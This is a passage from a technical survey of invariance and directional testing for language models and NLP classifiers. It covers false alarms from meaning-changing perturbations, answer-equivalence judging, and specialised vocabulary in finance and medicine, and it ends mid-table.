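To run an invariance test, the tester applies a perturbation t to an input x and compares the model's outputs for x and t(x). Let f(x) be the label the model chooses and p(x) the probability it reports, for instance that a tweet is positive. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if

f(t(x)) ≠ f(x) and |p(t(x)) − p(x)| > 0.1

The second condition is a tolerance for borderline cases. Suppose a model labels a tweet positive whenever the probability is above 50%. If a new city name moves the probability from 52% to 48%, the label changes but the model passes because the shift is only 0.04. The model also passes if the probability falls from 95% to 60%, because the label is still positive. The failure rate therefore cannot exceed the flip rate (the share of inputs whose label changes), but it can be lower.

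*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that compares numerical sentiment scores and allows a difference of 0.1. The tool counts a larger shift as a failure even if the sentiment stays positive, so its failure rates are not directly comparable with CheckList's.

Both rules depend on the perturbation being label-preserving. If O(x) is the correct answer for x, the test assumes that

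O(t(x)) = O(x)

An invariance test assumes that an edit to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. When that assumption is false, the model may be right to change its answer, and the reported failure is a false alarm. Comparing the model's two outputs cannot reveal the mistake, because the comparison doesn't use the correct answers.

### CheckList's invariance results

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment invariance tests on unlabelled tweets about airlines, using the same five models as in the negation tests. The table gives the failure rates in per cent.

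| Perturbation | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a neutral word | "the nightmare" → "our nightmare" | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random web address or user name | "@pi9QDK" at the end | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | "thanks" → "thakns" | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a location | "San Jose" → "Denver" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
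| Change a person's name | "Sharon" → "Erin" | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

Amazon's service failed almost a quarter of the cases in which the only change was an added web address or user name. The software generated these additions at random, without searching for ones that would mislead the model. Tweets often contain both, so this fault would affect ordinary use.

The models that recognise duplicate questions had similar problems. A typing error caused failures in 18.2% of cases for BERT and 12.0% for RoBERTa. Reversing the order of the two questions caused failures in 4.4% and 2.2%. The expectation that the prediction will stay the same is especially secure in this last test, because if one question duplicates another, the reverse is true by definition.

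These failure rates are far below the 100% that some services reached on negation, but they count changed predictions rather than wrong ones. A model that labels every sentence of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative fails the minimum functionality test completely. It would still pass an invariance test that replaced "plane" with "seat", because its wrong answer would not change.

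### Models that never change their answer

A sentiment model that returns "neutral" for every text would pass every invariance test, as would a path program that reports a distance of zero for every query. The sentiment model would be useless, but its failure rate would be 0% on all five tests in the table, lower than that of any of the real models.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem for image classifiers in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They call a constant classifier "trivially perturbation-robust" and conclude that an evaluation must test accuracy and sensitivity to real changes as well as invariance.

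Training for stability can move real models part of the way towards this extreme. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on the inference task while randomly replacing words with synonyms. They then ran two attacks that search for a word swap that fools the model. The synonym attack succeeds if the model changes an answer that should stay the same, and the antonym attack succeeds if it keeps an answer that should change. The table gives results in per cent for ordinary training, synonym training, and a balanced method that also uses antonyms.

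| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | synonyms | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | synonyms | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Synonym training made both models much more stable but also more likely to miss a real change. BERT's held-out accuracy barely changed, so neither that measure nor an invariance test would have revealed this problem. The synonym lists, which a program compiled from word similarities, may be part of the cause. One substitution was "incessant" for "continued", and a model that learns to ignore such swaps may also learn to ignore changes that matter.

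A model that always gives the same answer would pass every invariance test. The simplest protection is to include at least one test in which the answer should change. For this reason, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses seven invariance relations and one control that alters the meaning of the problem, which such a model would fail.

### Perturbations that change the correct answer

*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how often reported failures are false alarms. The researchers altered texts from five English datasets using four techniques, one from CheckList and three from research on attacking models, and ran the 8,000 resulting cases on versions of BERT. The tests reported 3,262 errors. The researchers sampled 500 of these reports and had three people give the correct answer for each altered text. In 44% of the sample, the majority's answer differed from the one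 the test expected, so the report was a false alarm.

At that rate, about 1,435 of the 3,262 reports would be false alarms and 1,827 would be real errors. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, apparently by mistake. The 44% rate covers all four techniques together. Attack techniques favour swaps that change the model's output, and a swap that reverses the meaning does this easily. CheckList's simpler changes may therefore produce fewer false alarms.

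Whether a change preserves the label also depends on the task. In an example from Huang and colleagues, replacing "home" with "cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the sentiment positive. In the inference task, however, the original sentence contradicts the hypothesis "I went out for the movie", while the altered sentence implies it. An invariance test using this edit would therefore be valid for sentiment analysis but would produce a false alarm for inference.

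Whether an invariance test raises a false alarm can also depend on the form of the model's output. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) treats "The movie was good" and "The movie was great" as a pair that should receive the same prediction. This is reasonable if the model chooses only between positive, neutral and negative. If it gives a numerical score, "great" should arguably score higher than "good", and a model that scores it higher could fail the test.

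Writing the changes by hand does not prevent such mistakes. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two earlier models from OpenAI and Google, with 50 items for each of two tasks. They wrote most perturbations themselves and used a script for typing errors. Several of their reported failures are doubtful:

- GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative. The second sentence describes a worse state.
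- GPT-4o answered yes when asked whether Orange County, California, requires aeroplanes to be quiet, and no when "silent" replaced "quiet". A limit on noise does not require silence, so both answers may be right.
- "The traffic is heavy" changed from negative to neutral when it became "She thinks the traffic is heavy." Racharak and colleagues suggest gender bias, but the new sentence also turns a statement into someone else's opinion. A matching test with "He thinks" would separate the two explanations.

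Even typing errors can create a new meaning. One of the study's examples turns "I'm so tired" into "I'm so tried", which contains a different English word. In another case, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes when asked whether the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but no when "sclerosis" was misspelled as "scleorsis". This looks like a real fault, because most readers would recognise the misspelling and nothing else in the question had changed.

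### Why good perturbations still produce many false alarms

Careful perturbations usually preserve meaning. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), people judged 94% of the texts altered by supposedly safe methods to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. For riskier methods, only 39% were meaningful and consistent with the original label. Automatic checks on rewording can also work well. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared such a check with human judgement on 1,072 pairs of reworded questions, and the two agreed on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

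These percentages describe all altered texts, whereas the 44% in *AEON* describes only those that produced a reported failure. False alarms are more common among reported failures because, when an alteration changes a text's meaning, a model that processes the new text correctly will change its answer, and the test counts that change as a failure.

Suppose a tester alters 1,000 inputs and the correct answer changes in 30 of them. A model that correctly changes its answer in all 30 cases will produce 30 false alarms. If it also wrongly changes its answer on 10% of the other 970 inputs, the test reports 97 real faults, and false alarms make up 24% of the reports. If it errs on only 1% of those inputs, the test reports about 10 real faults, and false alarms make up 75% of the reports.

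A test suite that was adequate for a weak model can produce mostly false alarms for a strong one, even though the tests have not changed. Testers need more accurate perturbations as the model improves. These are harder to write in specialised fields, where a technical term may have no true synonym.

### Failures and false alarms in the LLMORPH study

For their 2025 study, Cho and colleagues used the LLMORPH tool to run about 560,000 tests, the largest body of evidence on general-purpose language models. The average failure rate was 18%, with rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 70B and 21% for Hermes 2. All three models are now well behind the best available.

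The tests covered question answering, inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction, in which the model identifies how two people or things in a text are related. The table below gives the average failure rate for some of the relations under which the answer should stay the same.

| Change to the input | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace characters at random | 23 |
| Introduce keyboard mistakes | 21 |
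| Replace words with synonyms | 19 |
| Insert words | 17 |
| Paraphrase the text | 17 |
| Add spaces | 12 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | 11 |
| Change capital letters | 10 |
| No change | 10 |

The last row shows that the answers to identical inputs differed in about one test in ten. Some of the failures in the other rows must also come from this instability rather than from the change to the input.

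#### What the relations caught and missed

The datasets included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the metamorphic relations with ordinary labelled testing. In about 11% of tests, the model answered the original input correctly but violated the relation. Labelled testing on the original inputs would have missed these failures. In about 27%, the model answered the original input wrongly but satisfied the relation, usually because it repeated a similar error. In another 10%, both methods detected a failure. The relations therefore missed almost three quarters of the wrong answers to original inputs.

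The 11% includes some false alarms, so the real gain is smaller. Testers who have labels can also find many of these faults by checking the model's answer to the altered input against the original label, which still applies if the perturbation preserves it. The main advantage of invariance tests is therefore on unlabelled text.

For example, in *LLMORPH*, GPT-4o received a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and a question about what features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after the tool added some spaces it answered "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage does not say so. The test detects the inconsistency without anyone having to decide which answer the question's author wanted.

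#### How many reports were false alarms

The study's false-alarm rate of about 38% comes from a sample. Cho and colleagues drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, and three of the researchers divided them up for checking. (The paper's introduction puts the total at 937 and its results section at 967.)

Every combination contributed equally to the 38% figure. A tester running the whole suite would see a different rate, because the relations with the most violations would dominate. *LLMORPH* reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so a tester could avoid many false alarms by choosing relations carefully.

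The study identifies three relations that combined a high failure rate with few false alarms. Only one of them, inserting words, is an invariance relation. In the other two, the output should change. Swapping the two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, should reverse the relation, and writing nouns and adjectives in capitals should strengthen the sentiment. Changing capitalisation should make no difference in most tasks. In several tasks, a high share of the violations it produced were also real faults, but its failure rate was no higher than the rate for identical inputs.

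Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, the software simulated a misspelling in "What is the capital of Chile?" by changing "capital" to "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) reports a similar pattern for reading comprehension, where 55% of the false alarms came from edits that changed the meaning and therefore the answer.

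Repeating a test does not reliably separate false alarms from real faults. Cho and colleagues reran each violation until it had ten results. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty input change. This makes sense because a capable model will respond every time to a change that alters the correct answer.

### Filtering out doubtful cases

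Testers can try to remove bad perturbations before anyone reads the results. A common method is to convert the original and perturbed texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how similar they are. This works poorly for single-word changes because the rest of the text is identical, so the similarity stays high even if the changed word reverses the meaning. Comparing only the changed words is also unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that "accept" and "reject" have a similarity of 0.846 in BERT's embeddings, where 1 means identical.

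Their own method, AEON, gives extra weight to the changed word and its immediate neighbours, which help with words that have several meanings. One technique altered a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it was "100% charged" to "100% indicted". The two words are synonyms in a legal context but not next to "iPhone" and "charger". AEON also estimates how natural the new text sounds, and it discards cases that score too low on similarity or naturalness. The required similarity ranges from 0.87 for sentiment to 0.91 for deciding whether two questions mean the same.

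Filtering helped, but 26% of the remaining reports were still false alarms, down from 44% before filtering.

In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) keep the doubtful cases but give them less weight. They multiply a relation's failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In their example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. A second relation, which turns "Nothing - All good for purpose" into "Nohin! - All od fr purpe", has a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, so it scores 0.07 and ranks below the first.

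This adjustment suits garbled text, but it helps much less with a swap such as "powerful" for "terrible" in a long film review, because the two texts remain similar overall and the false alarm keeps most of its weight.

### Judging whether two free-text answers are the same

When a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, a program can compare two answers exactly. The inference task in the LLMORPH study had only three possible answers, and none of its false alarms came from comparing answers. An open question can have many correct answers, so the tester needs a rule for deciding whether two answers are equivalent.

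Word overlap is too strict a measure of whether two answers agree. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same in context but have a word-overlap score of zero. An invariance test that used this score would report a failure each time the model rephrased its answer.

Cho and colleagues compared embeddings instead. For relations that expect the same answer, the model passes if

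sim(f(x), f(t(x))) ≥ 0.8

where sim is the similarity of the two answers. They chose this threshold by examining trial results by hand and keeping 75% of the real faults, which means they accepted losing about a quarter of them to reduce false alarms. Even so, 31% of the false alarms in question answering arose because the comparison did not recognise that "unknown" and a differently worded refusal meant the same. In relation extraction, 24% arose because several answers were correct. Charles II was both the son of Charles I and his successor, for example, so a model that gave one answer before the change and the other after it made no mistake.

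A low similarity score also does not show what went wrong. *Robusto-2* (2026), a comparison of people and AI models on driving scenes, notes that two answers get a low score both when they contradict each other and when they address different questions. It therefore uses a language model as a judge, which first decides whether the answers are about the same thing and only then whether they agree.

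Language models are better than word matching at recognising equivalent answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measured how much a model's accuracy score varies when the prompt is reworded. The score varied much less with a language model as judge than with the usual scoring methods, and the study concludes that much of the apparent instability came from the scoring. The judge's decisions agreed closely with those of human annotators, which is evidence that the variation did not shrink simply because the judge was lenient and overlooked real differences.

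Judges differ in quality, however. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge rated how closely the five answers in a list agreed in meaning. On 100 lists, it gave the same score as two human experts 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. An invariance test needs only a yes-or-no decision about two answers, which should be easier, so the error rate should be below 34%. But a judge whose ratings are slightly off can still misjudge a borderline pair, causing a false alarm or a missed fault. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* found that a small judge differed from a much larger one mainly by rejecting less obvious rewordings, which would cause false alarms in an invariance test.

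For some tasks, the tester doesn't have to compare text. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent passes if two descriptions of the same task lead to the same final state, such as the same meeting in a calendar, whatever the agent wrote or did along the way. The comparison is then exact again, but this works only for tasks that end in a state a program can check, which excludes writing a legal opinion or replying to a patient.

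## Specialised vocabulary and the limits of word swaps

Company filings, court papers and medical notes use many everyday words in narrower or different senses. A word swap or word list that works for airline tweets can therefore produce tests with the wrong expected result when applied to these documents.

### Word lists that do not fit the field

Specialised vocabulary caused problems in text analysis before language models existed. Finance researchers used to measure the tone of company reports by counting negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a list from psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied the list to 50,115 annual reports that US-listed companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", made up 73.8% of the negative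 words counted. "Vice" is also on the list, so each mention of a vice-president added to a report's negative word count.

Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 words, including some that the Harvard list lacks, such as "restated" and "misstatement". The proportion of Harvard words in a report had no visible relation to the company's stock price in the days after filing, but the proportion of words from the new list did. The two lists gave similar results once Loughran and McDonald gave very common words less weight, which suggests that a few frequent words caused much of the error.

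A tester who fills templates from a general list will repeat these mistakes. If "liability" goes into a slot for negative words, the test marks a model wrong for calling an ordinary balance-sheet entry neutral. "The company restated its 2007 earnings" causes the opposite error, because it sounds neutral but means the earlier accounts were wrong. Loughran and McDonald note that companies often negate positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely negate negative ones ("not downgraded"), so CheckList's "The food is not poor" tests a pattern that seldom occurs in these reports.

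Lists made for one field also go out of date. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year its editors removed a word from a category. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that the listed negative words became less negative over time in annual reports. Companies have also adapted their wording to the list. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* describes a Canadian insurer whose staff checked their drafts with software and replaced listed words with synonyms that the list omits. These swaps improve the score without changing the message, so any system that relies on the list fails an invariance test in ordinary use.

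### Misspelled drug names

CheckList simulates typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters, and most readers can still recognise "thakns" as "thanks". But a small typo in a drug name can produce the name of another drug. Dropping two letters from "quinidine", a drug for irregular heartbeat, gives "quinine", a malaria drug. This edit does not preserve the label, so a model is right to change its answer.

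In some cases, the intended drug is unclear. Swapping the second and third letters of "fluoxetine" gives "fuloxetine", which is only one letter away from "duloxetine", a different antidepressant. A careful pharmacist would ask which was meant, so a test that accepts only the original answer would wrongly penalise a model for doing the same. A tester can catch both kinds of case by comparing each altered name with a complete list of drug names and discarding any that matches another drug or is about as close to another drug as to the original.

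Automatic detection is less reliable. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* reports F1 scores of 0.855 and 0.831 for two models built for this purpose, and 0.721 for GPT-4o, on names from RxNorm, the standard drug vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine. On a second set of names outside the models' vocabulary, both specialised models did worse on brand names than on generic ones.

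The position of the error also matters, because drug names often end in a standard suffix that indicates the type of drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names and found that language models described one of them, "dimicillin", as an antibiotic, because "-cillin" marks a family of antibiotics. They also tested 653 real drugs. Olmo 3's answers appeared to depend on the suffix for 12% to 18% of these drugs and showed little sign of knowledge about the particular drug for 51% to 59%, according to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, which develops Olmo 3.

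A typing error in the first half of a drug name leaves the suffix intact, so a model that reads only the suffix could give the same answer with or without the error, even if it doesn't recognise the drug. To rule this out, the tester needs questions whose answers differ between drugs with the same suffix.

### Everyday synonyms and abbreviations

A heart attack and cardiac arrest are different conditions, although many people use the terms interchangeably. In a heart attack, part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply, whereas in cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping. Swapping one term for the other changes the diagnosis and the emergency treatment. In law, robbery is taking property from a person by force or threat, while burglary usually means entering a building unlawfully to commit a crime. Even "charged" and "indicted", which *AEON* treats as synonyms in a legal context, are not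 fully interchangeable in the United States. An indictment there is a charge brought by a grand jury, and prosecutors can bring many charges without one.

To check such a swap, the tester has to look up both terms in the source that governs the answer, such as the criminal code of the relevant state or a clinical definition. Similarity scores from embeddings are a poor substitute because they are unreliable for single-word changes, as Huang and colleagues found on general text. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) uses medical knowledge to choose synonyms, through BioSyn, a program that matches different names for the same medical concept, but it then checks the result with embeddings, which have this weakness.

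Abbreviations raise a different problem, because one string can stand for several things. In a medical note, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. Replacing "MS" with "multiple sclerosis" preserves the label only if that is what the author meant. The reverse replacement removes information, so a model that becomes less certain may be responding correctly. Either replacement is safe when the document defines the abbreviation or makes its meaning clear elsewhere. Otherwise, someone who knows the patient or the specialty has to decide.

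### Measurements, left and right, and negated findings

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) compiled a dictionary of 247 terms, each with replacements that would change the meaning of a radiology report, and had radiologists validate it. One entry replaces "mild" with "severe". The degree is part of the finding in a radiology report, whereas sentiment tests often treat a change of degree as harmless.

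Numbers are the easiest case to check because a program can convert the units and compare the values. Changing "1.5 cm" to "15 mm" preserves the label because the lengths are equal. Paschali and colleagues include a change from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm, which makes the measured object less than a quarter as long. The tester should also exclude digits from the typing-error generator, since swapping two of them can turn "15 mg" into "51 mg". Units of time need more care than units of length because "thirty days" and "one month" are often different periods, so replacing one with the other can move a legal deadline.

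Swapping "left" and "right" changes the answer if the model must say which kidney has a stone, but not if it only has to say whether the report mentions a kidney stone. Even when the question doesn't ask about a side, replacing every "left" and "right" is unsafe. The body is not symmetrical, so pain in the lower right abdomen suggests appendicitis more strongly than pain in the lower left. The words also have other meanings, so "the patient left the ward" would become "the patient right the ward". The tester has to restrict the swap to phrases that name a side of the body, then ask a clinician whether the side affects the answer.

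Removing "no" from "no fracture" reverses the finding, but other rewordings are harder to judge. "No fracture seen" reports what the image showed, while "fracture excluded" rules the injury out, and a doctor may order another scan after the first but not after the second. General word lists also mislead here, since "the biopsy was negative" is usually good news. One check is to split the text before and after the edit into separate findings and compare them. Paschali and colleagues had a language model record the condition, location, severity and certainty of each finding. An expert needs to approve any edit that changes one of these four before it is used in an invariance test.

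In the same study, six models wrote plain-language summaries of 300 original and altered reports. The summaries by GPT-5-mini, the best of the six, fully reflected the substituted terms in about 39% of cases and partly in another 42% to 43%. Its summaries missed 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of changes to the certainty of a diagnosis.

These rates are only approximate. Some reports contained up to 16 substitutions, and a short summary may reasonably omit a few of them. The scorer was a language model, and it agreed only moderately with two radiologists (F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.56), although the radiologists agreed with each other no better (0.53). If two specialists often disagree about whether a summary reflects a change, the judgement is too uncertain for a strict pass-or-fail rule.

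### Brand and generic drug names

In some fields, certain terms are known to be interchangeable. A brand-name drug and its generic equivalent contain the same active ingredient, so swapping their names should rarely affect the answer to a medical question. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this to build a test called RABBITS, described in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They replaced drug names with their equivalents in two collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.

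The pairs came from RxNorm, which linked 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brand names. The researchers first removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". They then made the replacements automatically, and two physicians still found many errors:

- Some brands contain several drugs, but the generic name referred to only one.
- Some brands are for animals.
- A brand of cream could replace a drug that the patient in the question was receiving through a vein.
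- Names such as insulin and thyroxine refer to hormones that the body produces as well as to drugs, so a brand name did not always fit.

After further filtering with language models, a physician chose one brand for each generic name, which left 525 pairs. The two physicians checked the questions again and kept 726 in total.

Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average when brand names replaced generic drug names. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. The larger models matched brand and generic names with more than 97% accuracy when tested directly, but they did not always apply these matches when answering clinical questions.

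These models are now old, and some of the scores look doubtful. GPT-3.5 is listed at 97.3% on the original questions, well above its successor GPT-4o. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that models had memorised the questions from their training data. They found text from 99% of the MedQA test questions in a large public training dataset, compared with 34% for MedMCQA. However, the drop was larger on MedMCQA, which is the opposite of what memorised wording alone would predict.

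In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test of the same kind. They trained two versions of a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, to decide whether two drugs interact in a clinically significant way. One version received only the drugs' names, and the other also received facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it. The researchers then replaced both names in 556 drug pairs with synonyms from the DrugBank database and left the facts unchanged.

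| | Names only | Names and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict after the swap | 73.0% | 84.6% |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 0.229 | 0.125 |
| Correlation between the probabilities before and after | 0.399 | 0.822 |

The facts made the model more stable, but it still changed its verdict on about 15% of pairs. The version with only names changed its verdict on 27%, partly because it was a weak model. It was not much better than guessing at identifying which drugs interact, so many of its verdicts were probably borderline.

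The two studies also checked their swaps differently. Liang and colleagues filtered the synonyms with seven rules about form, which required, for example, a length of 4 to 60 characters and a spelling different enough from the original. None of the rules tests whether a synonym fits the clinical context, and the paper describes no review of the swaps by physicians. Most of the errors the physicians found in RABBITS would have passed such rules.

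### What terminologies can supply

RxNorm is one of more than 180 vocabularies in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the National Library of Medicine first released in 1990. UMLS groups different names for the same thing under one concept. To make a substitution, a program finds a medical term in the text, looks up its concept and picks another name from the group. It can replace "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but not with "cardiac arrest", which is a different concept.

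The same lookup can help compare outputs. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses it to decide whether two diagnoses written by a model name the same disease, and accepts a match only above a confidence of 0.85. On MedQA, UMLS settled 81% to 92% of the comparisons for all but one model. On a set with more specific diagnoses, it settled only 31% to 80%, because names such as "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species" have no entry in UMLS. The study uses embeddings for the rest, although they place some related but distinct diseases very close together.

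A terminology can also supply swaps that deliberately change what a text is about. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a model that labels medical articles by study design, such as randomised trial. The design does not depend on the disease, so replacing one cancer with another preserves the label, though the same swap would change the correct answer in a test of diagnosis. They limited the swaps to categories such as drugs, diseases and body parts, and did not change words about method.

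In one of their examples, a sentence about diet and "colorectal cancer" became one about diet and "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV". The term is valid, but hardly anyone would write it in that sentence, and a model might fail because of the odd phrasing.

Two names for the same concept are also not always interchangeable. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) points out that UMLS connects its vocabularies without imposing a single system of meaning on them. A terminology therefore works best as a source of candidate swaps, with a person who can see the whole sentence and the question making the final decision. The study also found that many publications do not report which release of UMLS they used or how they filtered it, and other researchers can't reproduce a set of swaps without those details.

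### Choosing words by their influence on the model

The methods described so far choose words by their meaning. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, choose them by their effect on the model. They compared several ways of measuring that effect, and a simple one called occlusion worked best. It blanks out one word at a time and records how much the model's score for its prediction falls:

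influence of word w = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here f is the score. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works for behavioural testing. The other methods need access to the model's internals.

A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, then rewrites the text in one of two ways. It removes or weakens the most influential word, for example by changing "superb" to "good", or it inserts a distracting word taken from examples that the model had misclassified. In both cases, the correct label is supposed to stay the same.

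#### Checking that the meaning survives

Two automatic checks follow. The first uses a model trained on the inference task to estimate whether the original text x and the rewritten text x′ imply each other. It accepts the rewrite only if

min{P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x)} > 0.08

Checking both directions matters because "The acting was superb and the plot was weak" implies "The plot was weak", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first. Checking only whether the first implies the second would miss the lost information.

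The second check measures how natural the text sounds. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here GPT-2) assigns lower probability to the words in a text. The check rejects a rewrite if the logarithm of the perplexity rises by more than 0.3, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of about 35%.

#### The gain in valid failures

Chen and Besenk tested DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B. They trained each model on three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, and labelling software issues on GitHub as bugs, requests for improvements or questions. The table gives the share of generated texts that changed the model's prediction and passed both checks, averaged over models and tasks.

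| How the text changes | Valid failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite that weakens the most influential word | 4.63 |
| Rewrite that weakens a random word | 3.91 |
| Rewrite that inserts a distracting word, guided by influence | 2.76 |
| Rewrite that inserts a distracting word, unguided | 2.67 |
| Distracting word placed at the start | 2.20 |
| Word deleted without rewriting | 1.48 |
| Distracting word inserted at random | 1.15 |

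The study's main result is that its method finds 2.30 times as many valid failures as simpler techniques. That ratio compares the average rate for the two guided rewrites (3.70%) with the average for the last three rows (about 1.61%). Most of the gain comes from having a language model rewrite the text. Choosing the word by its influence raised the rate from 3.91% to 4.63% for rewrites that weakened words, but made no reliable difference for rewrites that inserted them.

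The method is also slow. Each rewritten text took about 4.71 seconds to produce, against 0.22 for the simple techniques. By these figures, finding a valid failure takes roughly 127 seconds of computing time instead of 14. The extra time may still be worthwhile if it saves human effort, because people judged 74.1% of the rewrites with a weakened word to be natural and correctly labelled, but only 19.3% of the texts with a deleted word.

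The checks removed many apparent failures. Deleting influential words from film reviews changed DistilBERT's prediction in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after checking. In some of the failures that remained, BART-large misclassified software issues after the word "bug" was deleted, even when the rest of the text clearly described an error.

#### How far the checks can be trusted

People agreed that 94.7% of the texts accepted by the first check kept their original label. The other 5.3% did not, while valid failures make up only 3.70% of the guided rewrites. Since mislabelled texts are more common among reported failures, false alarms could account for far more than 5.3% of those failures. The threshold of 0.08 is also lenient. One of the study's own examples, which changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", scores 0.65 and passes easily, although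 the new sentence is arguably negative.

"Specialized" in the study's title refers to small models trained for one task. None of the three tasks involves medical or legal terms, and Chen and Besenk did not test whether a general inference model would reject "cardiac arrest" as a replacement for "heart attack". Weakening an influential word is especially risky in medicine, because changing "severe" to "mild" alters the meaning of a radiology report, whereas a film review stays positive if "superb" becomes "good". A tester in such a field could still use occlusion to find the words a model depends on, then take replacements from a terminology and have a specialist approve them.

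## Directional tests and medically plausible change

In a directional test, the tester changes something that matters in the input and states in advance how the output should change. For example, the tester might change "mild" to "severe" in a radiology report. The same edit would invalidate an invariance test, because it may also change the correct answer.

### Scores and stated answers

Some directional tests check a score, which must not move the wrong way. Let s(x) be the score for input x, such as how positive a tweet is, and let t be an edit that should lower it. Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure if

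s(t(x)) − s(x) > 0.1

If the edit should raise the score, they count a failure when the score falls by more than 0.1.

Other directional tests have a stated answer y that is correct after the edit, whatever the model answered before. The model fails if

f(t(x)) ≠ y

The score test does not require the score to change. Some leniency is reasonable, because a tweet that already has the lowest possible score cannot become more negative when the tester adds an insult. But a sentiment model that gives every tweet the same score would pass this test and every invariance test. A test that states the expected answer, y, is better at catching such models, since a model that never changes its answer passes only when that answer is y.

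### CheckList's directional results

For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added a short phrase to the end of airline tweets. The table gives the failure rates in per cent.

| Added phrase | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "You are extraordinary." | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Negative | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

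Google's score became more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases after the tester added an insult. One possible cause is that the service averages its scores over sentences, so a mild insult after a harsh complaint could make the whole tweet look less negative. BERT hardly ever failed either test, although it had failed most cases with the negation at the end. RoBERTa handled those negations far better but failed more than 10% of the cases here, so a good result on one type of test did not predict a good result on another.

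The tests for duplicate questions have stated answers.

| Edit | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
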